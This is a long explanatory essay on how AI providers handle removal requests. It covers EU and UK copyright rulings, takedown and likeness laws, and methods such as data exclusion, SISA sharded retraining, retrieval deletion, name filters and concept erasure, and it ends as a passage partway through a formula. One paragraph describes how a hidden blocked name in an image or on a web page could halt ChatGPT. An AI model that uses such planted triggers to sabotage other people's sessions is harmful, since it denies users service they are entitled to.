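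The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of general-purpose models, but these mostly apply going forward. Providers must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a summary of their training data. Cornelißen notes that Szpunar pointed to this summary as a way for rightsholders to check on developers. It will help a large publisher more than the painter, because it describes datasets and the most heavily scraped domains but doesn't list individual works. The European Commission's guidelines don't require providers to retrain models released before August 2025, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible for training already done.

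An opt-out applies mainly to the next model a provider trains. Article 4(3) doesn't require the provider to respond by editing the painter's name out of its current weights.

### Is a trained model itself a copy?

Within a week of each other in November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. If they can, a rightsholder may be able to demand that the provider remove the copy from the weights, even if a filter stops users from seeing it. Otherwise, the provider may only have to control the output.

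The Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and a children's birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT returned the lyrics largely word for word when asked simple questions with web search switched off. OpenAI replied that its models store no texts, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for any copies in the answers they requested.

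The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because they had been in the training data and the answers were too long and specific to match them by chance. European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". In the court's view, that includes lyrics spread across millions of numerical weights, if someone can make them readable again. The mining exception covers copies that a developer makes to analyse texts, but the court held that it doesn't cover lyrics still retrievable from the finished model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because the users had typed only simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed.

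Kangxin's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough for infringement, without any physical copy in the model, and that this undermines the mining exception. The objection has some force as a warning about later cases, because a patient user with a long enough prompt might extract many texts that a model had barely retained. But in the Munich case the lyrics were easy to obtain, and someone who asks for a song and receives its lyrics would find it odd to hear that the system doesn't contain them. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the same court has since ruled the same way on music in *GEMA v Suno*.

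In the London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty withdrew its claim about training because Stability had trained Stable Diffusion outside the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but rejected the claim because the model's weights don't store copies of Getty's pictures, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

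The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty never claimed Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing anything, if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The London judge had no example of a memorised photograph to consider, whereas the Munich case involved nine sets of memorised lyrics. An English court might rule differently on a model that reproduced a Getty photograph as readily as ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of "Atemlos".

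Other parts of the *Getty* case show that a rightsholder sometimes needs only a small change. Getty dropped its claim about particular outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. It also won a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion put imitations of Getty's watermarks on pictures. To meet that complaint, a provider has to remove only the watermark.

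Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it referred to "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 10 November 2026. Getty sought a finding that Stability had infringed its copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

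Getty argues on appeal that the fault lies in how Stability made the model, whether or not any photograph survives in it. Unlearning a photograph wouldn't cure that fault. A win for Getty would therefore require Stability to obtain a licence, train a new model or stop supplying the old one in Britain, any of which would affect all its British users. If Getty loses, British rightsholders can still try to prove that a model memorised a particular work, and the remedy could then be limited to that work.

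### What it takes to call something a copy

Scholars, like the courts, are divided over memorisation, and MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* contrasts two positions. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that memorisation is a property of the model. On their view, if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a training work by querying the model, something equivalent to a copy is already in the weights, whatever the user intended. Larroyed, in 2025, challenges any use of memorisation as a legal concept.

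Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* why existing law gives so little help. A generator's output usually involves chance, so the same prompt may return a protected passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Courts have never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it under copyright law. Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including Stability AI in the artists' case, but had no clients when the article appeared.

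The functional test has the advantage that a provider can carry it out. A tester can ask for a song by its title, or give the model the first line, and count how often the lyrics appear. The Munich lyrics would meet the test, a text that appears once in a million attempts would not, and cases in between would be disputed. The test also keeps the removal small, because it extracts a particular work. A style can't be extracted in that sense, because prompting for it only produces new pictures in that style.

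### The *Like Company* opinion

The Court of Justice could settle some of this for the EU, though perhaps not in its first case on the subject. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a pool 25 metres long and a public debate about the project, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued Google under a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. It also alleged that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles.

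Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles and he doesn't regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. He discussed training anyway, for completeness. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that using protected works to train language models involves acts of reproduction, and his discussion of those acts includes a subsection on "the trained model in itself". He also warns that on hypothetical matters he will sometimes express only a provisional view, which he may refine in later cases. Neither OpenAI nor GEMA can therefore treat the opinion as settling whether weights contain copies. The judges have yet to rule, and if they follow his advice they won't decide the point.

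Szpunar's advice on output is firmer. Gemini had found the article through a live web search, so the dispute didn't depend on the model's weights. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he distinguishes the facts in an article, which anyone may repeat, from how the article expresses them. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot obtained it unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Paraphrase isn't automatically a defence, but Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets the test for infringement, as Rijo reports.

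On this view, a publisher can ask Google to stop Gemini from retelling its articles too closely, but not to remove information about Kozsó or his dolphins from Gemini. Another newspaper's readers can still ask about them. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such close retelling is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. Both tests concern the chatbot's output.

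Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected to a line of questioning by Szpunar at the hearing and defended treating training and output separately. Separate treatment tends to help other users, because a court that treats the two as one act could respond to an infringing summary with an order against the whole model. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI only as a service. People who run downloaded models on their own computers would probably lose most from that, because the developer of a downloadable model cannot control what it returns.

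### Takedown notices, faces and voices

Takedown laws were developed for websites that store what their users post. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rightsholder's notice must identify the work and the infringing material, and the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a notice should give the exact location of the content, such as a web address, and the host must give reasons to the user whose content it removes.

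Takedown rules work well for a gallery where people share generated pictures, because each picture has its own address. A generator makes a new picture for every prompt, so there is nothing to locate until a user asks for it. When a studio sends a takedown notice to the generator's provider, the provider has to turn it into a description of outputs to block, and the studio's lawyer may describe them too broadly. It is reasonable to block pictures in which the studio's mouse is recognisable, but blocking all "cartoon mice" would also stop a great many legitimate pictures of other mice.

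The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person they show. These include real images and "digital forgeries", which are made with software and which a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic images. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

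The notice procedure covers only the reported image and identical copies of it. A woman who finds a forged nude of herself on a forum can have it removed, while her holiday photographs and pictures of women who look like her stay up. The procedure does not require anyone to remove her face from an image model, and it may not apply at all to a service that only generates pictures and does not host users' posts.

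The Act can still lead to excessive removals. A platform is not liable for taking down an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and the Act has no counter-notice procedure. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and can be penalized only for leaving an image up, so they will tend to remove it. The speed helps victims of forgeries a good deal, and a mistake normally affects only one lawful image.

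A company that makes an image generator may also want to stop it from producing such forgeries. It could remove the woman's face from the weights, but that might distort similar faces. It could remove nudity, but that would harm the work of life-drawing students and medical illustrators. Refusing to make sexual images of identifiable real people targets the harm she complains about much more closely.

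Publicity rights, which exist in many US states, protect people against unauthorised commercial use of their identity. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial after she declined to sing in it. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was wrongful. The ruling gave Midler no power over singers who happened to sound like her. News reports, biographies and satire also generally remain lawful, even if the person they depict objects.

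In a few cases, the whole tool has to be removed. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, creates liability for knowingly distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A voice model that a fan trained on one country singer's recordings could fall under it. Deleting that model would do other people very little harm, because it does hardly anything except imitate him. A general music generator has many other purposes, so the same singer could normally only require that it stop imitating his voice.

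### What each request covers

The table gives a starting point for the most common requests. National laws differ, and the appeals in Munich and London may change the entry for memorised works.

| Type of request | What must go | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove my style" | Nothing for the style itself; only outputs that recognisably reproduce a particular work | The style, the genre and other artists' work |
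| Claim about a work that the model reproduces | Recognisable copies in the output and, on the Munich court's view, the memorised copy in the weights | The work's facts, ideas and theme; other works |
| Claim about a cartoon character | Outputs in which the protected version is recognisable | Versions in the public domain, lawful parodies and unrelated characters |
| Opt-out before the developer copies the work | The work, from any training data that relies on the Article 4 exception | Material from everyone who hasn't opted out |
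| Opt-out after training | The work, from future collection, and arguably stored copies that mining no longer requires | The existing model, unless it contains a copy |
| Publisher's complaint about a chatbot's answers, following Szpunar | Answers that replace the article by reusing its expression; use of articles obtained unlawfully | The facts in the news |
| Notice under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The intimate image and known identical copies | Lawful images of the same person and of people who look like her |
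| Publicity-rights claim about a face or voice | The unauthorised commercial use; in Tennessee, also a tool made mainly to imitate that person | News, biography, satire and people who look or sound similar |

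## Choosing where to remove: training data, weights, retrieval or output

If the painter has a good claim about *Harbour at Low Tide* and the blogger has one about the details of her treatment, their providers have to decide where to act. They can leave the material out of the next model's training data, retrain the current model without it, delete a document that the system looks up before answering, or filter the output. They can also edit the existing weights, which takes much less computation than retraining but tends to damage what the model has learned about related subjects.

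A provider will often need more than one of these. For example, deleting the blog from the training data doesn't change the current chatbot, so the blogger also needs a remedy that takes effect now.

### Leaving the data out of the next model

In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training, and later complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the answer. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what followed. OpenAI explained that its training data doesn't link information to particular identities and that, unlike a search engine, it has no index for looking up a person. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address. It searched for the complainant's email address and didn't find it.

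The complainant also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI replied that it would filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and would not train on content from their account. The commission asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied. It received no reply and closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

This kind of exclusion takes little extra work, because a developer filters its training data anyway, but it misses a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that a search for an identifier can't find every mention of a person. A filter that searches for an email address would miss a newspaper article about the complainant or a forum post under a nickname.

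A filter that searches for the person's name would catch more pages, but it would also catch pages about other people. If the blogger shares her name with a violinist, dropping every page that contains it removes the violinist from the next model too. The chatbot would have no information about the violinist, and she would probably never find out why. The developer can avoid this by excluding the blog's web address instead of the blogger's name, along with any other pages the blogger identifies.

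Broad exclusion rules can make a model noticeably worse. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users found the new model worse at drawing people. Stability loosened the filter and trained the model further for version 2.1, released about two weeks later.

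### Retraining from scratch

Researchers judge every other way of removing data from weights against full retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this standard to define successful unlearning. A training method can produce many different models from the same dataset. When a model trained on the painter's picture later unlearns it, the unlearning has worked if every possible resulting model is exactly as likely as it would have been had the dataset never contained the picture.

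The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The program starts from random weights and draws its batches at random, so two runs on the same pictures end with different weights. This makes removal hard for outsiders to verify. If the provider gives the painter's lawyer new weights, a difference from the old ones doesn't prove that the painter's work was removed. The lawyer needs evidence of how the provider trained the model and what data it used.

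Each adjustment during training starts from the weights left by all the earlier ones, so the provider cannot fully remove the picture's influence by calculating how much it changed the weights and subtracting that amount. If the model was trained on *Harbour at Low Tide* in the first hour, the picture slightly altered how the model responded to all later training data. Subtracting the first adjustment would leave those later effects in place.

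Retraining without the person's data avoids the problem but takes about as much computation as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed that training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so leaving out one picture in a billion shortens training by only a billionth. Retraining a large commercial model for each request is therefore impractical, which leaves the periodic retraining that CNIL suggests, where one run handles many requests.

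Retraining a model without one person's work usually does little harm to people whose work is similar, for the same reason that leaving one painter out beforehand does little harm. Bourtoule and colleagues say accuracy can still fall when the removed examples make up too large a share of the data or are "prototypical", meaning especially typical of their category. If one printmaker supplied most of the clear examples of an obscure technique, removing them would make the model less useful to other printmakers who use that technique.

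Retraining also changes the model for all users, including those with no interest in harbours. A designer who has spent months refining prompts may get different results from them. Retraining doesn't remove copies of the old weights from other people's computers, or prevent the new model from learning the same things from a different source, as with CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse.

### Retraining one shard

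Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") that gives the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains a small model on each, with no exchange between the models during training. When a removal request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the data.

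For example, a developer might train a program to sort paintings by subject, such as harbour, mountain or portrait. If the training set has 1.2 million pictures and the program goes through it twice, an ordinary training run would process 2.4 million pictures, counting repeats.

With SISA, the developer splits the pictures into four shards of 300,000 and splits each shard into three slices of 100,000. It trains each small model in steps:

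1. It makes one pass over the first slice (100,000 views) and saves the weights.
2. It adds the second slice, makes one pass over both (200,000 views) and saves the weights again.
3. It adds the third slice and makes one pass over all three (300,000 views).

That comes to 600,000 views for each small model and 2.4 million for all four, the same as before. To classify a new painting, the program shows it to all four models and takes a majority vote.

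Now the painter asks for one picture to be removed. The developer finds its shard, goes back to the last weights saved before the model was trained on that slice, and repeats the training from there without the picture. The other three models stay as they are.

| Location of the picture | Steps to repeat | Picture views (roughly) | Compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slice | 1, 2 and 3 | 600,000 | 4 times faster |
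| Second slice | 2 and 3 | 500,000 | 4.8 times faster |
| Third slice | 3 | 300,000 | 8 times faster |

With S shards and R slices per shard, a single request is at best S × (R + 1) / 2 times faster, which here gives 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. The only extra resource slicing needs is disk space for the saved weights.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If twelve people each ask for one picture to be removed and the developer handles the requests together, the chance that a particular shard contains none of the twelve is (3/4)¹², or about 3 per cent, so the developer should expect to retrain nearly everything. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

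For the same reason, removing one painter's twelve pictures, scattered across the dataset, takes as much retraining as removing one picture each from twelve people. A developer can prevent this by keeping each person's material in a single shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also tested a version that groups data by how likely people are to withdraw it, for a company whose users live in countries with different attitudes to privacy. Both methods require the developer to know whose data it has. A developer in OpenAI's position, with no index of individuals, couldn't sort its data this way, and copies of the painter's work from gallery and fan pages would end up spread across many shards.

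#### What sharding costs other users

Each small model learns from a fraction of the data, so it is weaker than one large model would be. Combining the models' votes makes up for some of this weakness. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the loss in performance using 20 shards with 50 slices each.

| Task | Requests | Compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times faster | Under 2 percentage points |
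| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times faster | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times faster | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Losing nearly a fifth of that accuracy to save about a quarter of the retraining time is a very bad trade. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 percentage points with transfer learning, in which each small model starts from one already trained on other data. But the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, so someone whose photograph was used to train the starting model would still have to ask for a full retraining.

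SISA gives every user a worse model from the first day, even if nobody ever requests a removal, while the other methods affect bystanders only when a request arrives. The loss is likely to be worst for unusual subjects, because small models do badly when they have few examples of a category. If the dataset contains 40 pictures of Faroese rowing boats, each of the four models gets about ten.

Researchers still use SISA for programs that sort things into categories. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applied it to removing an entire category from an image classifier. SISA is much harder to use for a chatbot or an image generator. It combines several models' outputs by vote, which works when each output is a label such as "harbour", but there is no obvious way to take a vote among different pictures of a harbour.

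*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) ran into this problem with models that generate artificial database records. Its solution was to generate some of the records with each small model and then combine them. That works for a table with thousands of rows, but someone who asks for one picture of a harbour would get it from a model trained on only a quarter of the data.

### Deleting from a search index or document store

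Some chatbots look things up before answering. They search the web or a collection of documents, pick the passages that best match the question, and add them to the prompt. If the blogger's old posts reach the chatbot this way, the provider can delete them from the collection or block the page from its searches. The provider also has to delete anything it made from the posts, such as cached copies and the numerical summaries of each passage used for searching.

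Deleting a document from the retrieval collection takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and the provider can restore a document deleted by mistake just as easily. The weights don't change, so the chatbot can discuss depression as well as before. But people who needed that particular document can lose out. In a hospital's collection, for instance, one letter may mention two patients, and deleting it for one of them also removes information about the other. It would be better to black out the first patient's name and the paragraph about them.

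Removing material from retrieval may not be enough, because the model may have learned the same material during training. The provider can test for this by switching the search off and asking the same questions again. When GEMA did this with its song lyrics, the model still produced them.

Online search can also help by adding information to a model's answers. ChatGPT has stopped producing a false murder story about Hjalmar Holmen since OpenAI gave it online search, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). The story was more alarming because it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb argues that he can't be sure the falsehood is gone from the model unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

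noyb is right that the search feature didn't remove anything. As a remedy for Holmen's main fear, that someone would read the story and believe it, it still seems rather good, and other people called Holmen lose nothing by it. It does depend on there being accurate pages to find. A private person with no presence on the web gives the system nothing to put in place of an invention.

### Filtering the output

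The simplest output filter checks the model's text against a list of forbidden words, either before the user sees it or as it appears. A more elaborate one uses a second model to judge whether an answer reveals someone's medical history or a picture shows the studio's mouse. Either can be running within a day, which is why regulators and providers turn to filters first.

A filter leaves the weights intact, so the provider can undo a mistake by deleting a line from a list, but anyone who can use the model without the filter can still get the material. How much the filter harms other people depends on what triggers it. A filter triggered by a name affects everyone with that name.

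#### Six names that ended a chat

In late November 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT could not say the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat would end wherever the name appeared in the prompt, even in the middle of a long conversation. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result.

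Users soon found five more names that did this: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) identified the cause as a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that stops the output whenever the name appears. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface had no trouble with the names. The models could therefore still produce them, and only the ChatGPT website and app blocked them.

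OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that by Tuesday 3 December his name worked again, but the other five names still didn't. At the time, OpenAI confirmed unblocking only David Mayer's name.

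The most informative account came from Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whose name was on the list. He asked OpenAI about the filter and reported its answers in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI told him that it treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model repeatedly produced false statements about the person. It said it had added the filter as a patch in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and had barely changed it since, but that a more refined approach was on its to-do list.

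OpenAI wouldn't discuss anyone else's case with Zittrain, so the reasons for the other names have to be pieced together.

| Name | Likely person | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | He threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, which he wrote about in April 2023. He didn't sue, and says OpenAI never contacted him. |
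| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | He made no request. OpenAI had checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors, and added him after seeing the results. |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection regulator | He had publicised his own requests to OpenAI to block content using his personal data. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the connection. |
| David Faber | Presenter on the American channel CNBC | Unknown |
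| David Mayer | Unknown | OpenAI says it was a mistake. |

When ChatGPT wouldn't say the name "David Mayer", some internet users suspected the reason was David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, who said he had made no request to remove it. Others pointed to a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. He had spent his last years with blocked payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name as an alias. The New York Times asked OpenAI whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's behaviour for its article *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), but the company wouldn't say. If it was, the rebel's use of the alias also kept ChatGPT from saying the professor's name.

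Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* attributes the filter to OpenAI's wish to avoid nuisance lawsuits. This fits Hood, whose name stopped working about a month after he threatened to sue, but it fits other cases less well. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation, yet Ars Technica found that his name worked normally. Turley and Zittrain never threatened legal action. OpenAI says it blocks the names of people about whom the model persistently produces false claims. That explanation accounts for more of the blocked names, though nobody outside the company can check it.

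#### Who else the filter affected

ChatGPT's filter on the name David Mayer could affect other people who share it, of whom there may be thousands. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who would be unable to get help sorting a class list because a pupil had that name. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their own name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, after which it refused to acknowledge the new name. These people had nothing to do with any false story, and could not have known why the service failed them until newspapers covered it.

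The filter also let strangers sabotage other people's use of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and an ordinary user would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner could put a forbidden name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

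The people on the list were not obviously better off either. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that OpenAI corrected the false story about him by removing him altogether, so his only choices were to appear as a wrongdoer or not to appear. He asks whether there should be a right to be known alongside the right to be forgotten, and notes that American courts have no precedent for a right to be known. A lawyer or author who depends on being found might well prefer an occasional error to being removed.

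Hood's case is the clearest example of a remedy that went further than the complaint. ChatGPT had reversed his role in a bribery scandal. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers say he reported the bribery at Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer owned by Australia's central bank. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled the dispute by agreeing to filter out the false statements. The block that users found also covered true statements about him and anything about other people named Brian Hood.

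A narrower filter would have been difficult to write, however. A rule that stopped any answer containing both "Brian Hood" and "bribery" would also have blocked accurate answers crediting him with exposing bribery. The filter would have had to distinguish those from answers that accused him of it. In 2023 that would have meant having a second model read every answer, and the second model would have made mistakes too. Zittrain makes the related point that a model's answers vary so much with the wording of the prompt that only a coarse filter can reliably keep a particular word out.

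That is a fair defence of a temporary patch in early 2023, but a weaker one for leaving it in place for almost two years, particularly for people who hadn't asked for it. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that developers need ways to tell apart people who share a name. Even a modest version, such as applying the rule only when the conversation mentions Australia, a mayor or the central bank, would let the teacher sort her class list.

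A filter on one product can also leave the same problem in another. In 2023, The Washington Post found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the invented story about Turley. A block on the ChatGPT website would not have prevented that. A requester should therefore ask which products a filter covers, and test each of them.

Zittrain would like providers to disclose such interventions. The Berkman Klein Center runs Lumen, a public database that has long recorded changes to Google's search results after copyright complaints and some other legal demands. No comparable database exists for chatbots. Lumen leaves out privacy requests because publishing them raises problems, and a public list of blocked names would too. A message telling the user that a filter blocked the answer, with a way to report a mistake, would reveal less than a list and still help other people named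 David Mayer.

#### Blocking one false fact

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for him. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible.

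noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could block information on certain prompts, such as those containing Max Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything about him. If the report is accurate, Schrems had the same choice that Turley describes. Blocking his incorrect birthday would also have prevented people from using ChatGPT to read about his court cases against Facebook.

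The answer makes sense for a filter that recognises only names, but it is less convincing for filters in general. A second model could check whether a response gives Schrems's date of birth and remove only that sentence. The check might miss some wordings, and running it for thousands of people would cost money, but these problems make a narrow block difficult rather than impossible. A regulator who is told that a narrow block is impossible should ask which kind of filter the provider has tried.

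No regulator has ruled on the point. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried to get the two sides to settle in May 2024. OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The complaint was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

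Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations involving ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). For now, no ruling settles whether a provider may block a whole name to suppress one false fact.

### Voices, faces and artists' names

Names are triggers that people easily share, but people can also share voices. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew Sky after her lawyers wrote to the company.

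OpenAI said that Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different professional actress. The Washington Post, citing documents and recordings, reported that the company had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson. If so, the actress was not imitating anyone, but OpenAI still withdrew the product that used her voice because it reminded people of Johansson, who was more famous.

The case against OpenAI had some basis. Altman had posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration, inviting the comparison he later rejected. The *Midler* ruling was about deliberate imitation, so a court would have considered what OpenAI intended when it chose and promoted the voice. Because OpenAI withdrew Sky voluntarily, no court examined that question or the interest of the actress who voiced Sky in keeping her voice in use. Removing the voice from the menu was at least easy to reverse and didn't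 affect the other voices.

Blocking a historical figure's likeness mostly harms people who want to depict that figure. OpenAI's video app Sora launched in autumn 2025 and at first let users generate videos of people who had died. Some users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, at the request of King's estate, OpenAI paused all depictions of him while it strengthened its guardrails. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

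OpenAI acknowledged at the time that people had strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures. Pausing all depictions of King stopped the demeaning videos, but also stopped a teacher who wanted to show her class the March on Washington. A filter for degrading content would have allowed her video, but it would have had to judge each video, and any demeaning one it missed would have hurt King's family. The broad rule is easy to defend for a short pause, but the teacher's loss matters more the longer the pause lasts.

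An artist's name can stop working in prompts even if nobody has filtered it or asked for its removal. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, users complained that adding "Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had much effect. Thousands of people had been using the name of Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, to get dramatic fantasy scenes. He had objected publicly, and many users assumed that Stability had removed him.

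Emad Mostaque, Stability's head at the time, denied it. The company had replaced the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on a dataset it never published, and that encoder evidently associated Rutkowski's name with a certain look. The new one was trained on a public dataset and associated the two only weakly. The image model could still produce a dragon in stormy light, but users had to describe what they wanted.

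This is close to what Rutkowski might have asked for, and it did less harm than removing his style would have. People could no longer use his name as a shortcut, but they could still generate fantasy art in general. Users could also avoid the change. The older versions of Stable Diffusion were still free to download, and in 2023 a user trained a small add-on file on Rutkowski's pictures and published it for anyone who wanted his style back.

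## Editing the weights: how removal methods work and why they damage neighbours

A provider that publishes its weights for download can't rely on a filter, because users can switch it off. If retraining costs too much, the provider has to edit the existing weights. Most editing methods start from a name or a short description and change how the model responds to it. If the provider enters the painter's name, the method targets everything the model associates with her, although copyright gives her at most a claim over recognisable copies of works such as *Harbour at Low Tide*.

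Every method has a step where it can't separate what is unique to the painter from what she shares with other people, and that step differs from method to method.

### Training the model away from a name

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise. At each of dozens of steps, it predicts which part of the current picture is noise and removes some of it. Before these steps begin, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its words. The image network uses the embeddings through its cross-attention layers, which match words to areas of the picture.

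The network can make its prediction with the prompt or without it. The difference between the two is the prompt's contribution, and image software normally multiplies it so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) uses the same difference in reverse. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe a procedure that needs only the name and no pictures:

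1. Copy the model and freeze the original.
2. Let the new copy partly generate a picture from the painter's name.
3. Have the frozen original predict the noise in that picture twice, once with her name and once without a prompt.
4. Subtract the difference from the prediction without a prompt. The result is the target.
5. Adjust the new copy so that its own prediction for her name moves closer to the target, and repeat 1,000 times.

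Write N(x, c) for the original's prediction for a half-finished picture x and a name c, and N(x) for its prediction without a prompt. The target is then

N(x) − η × [N(x, c) − N(x)]

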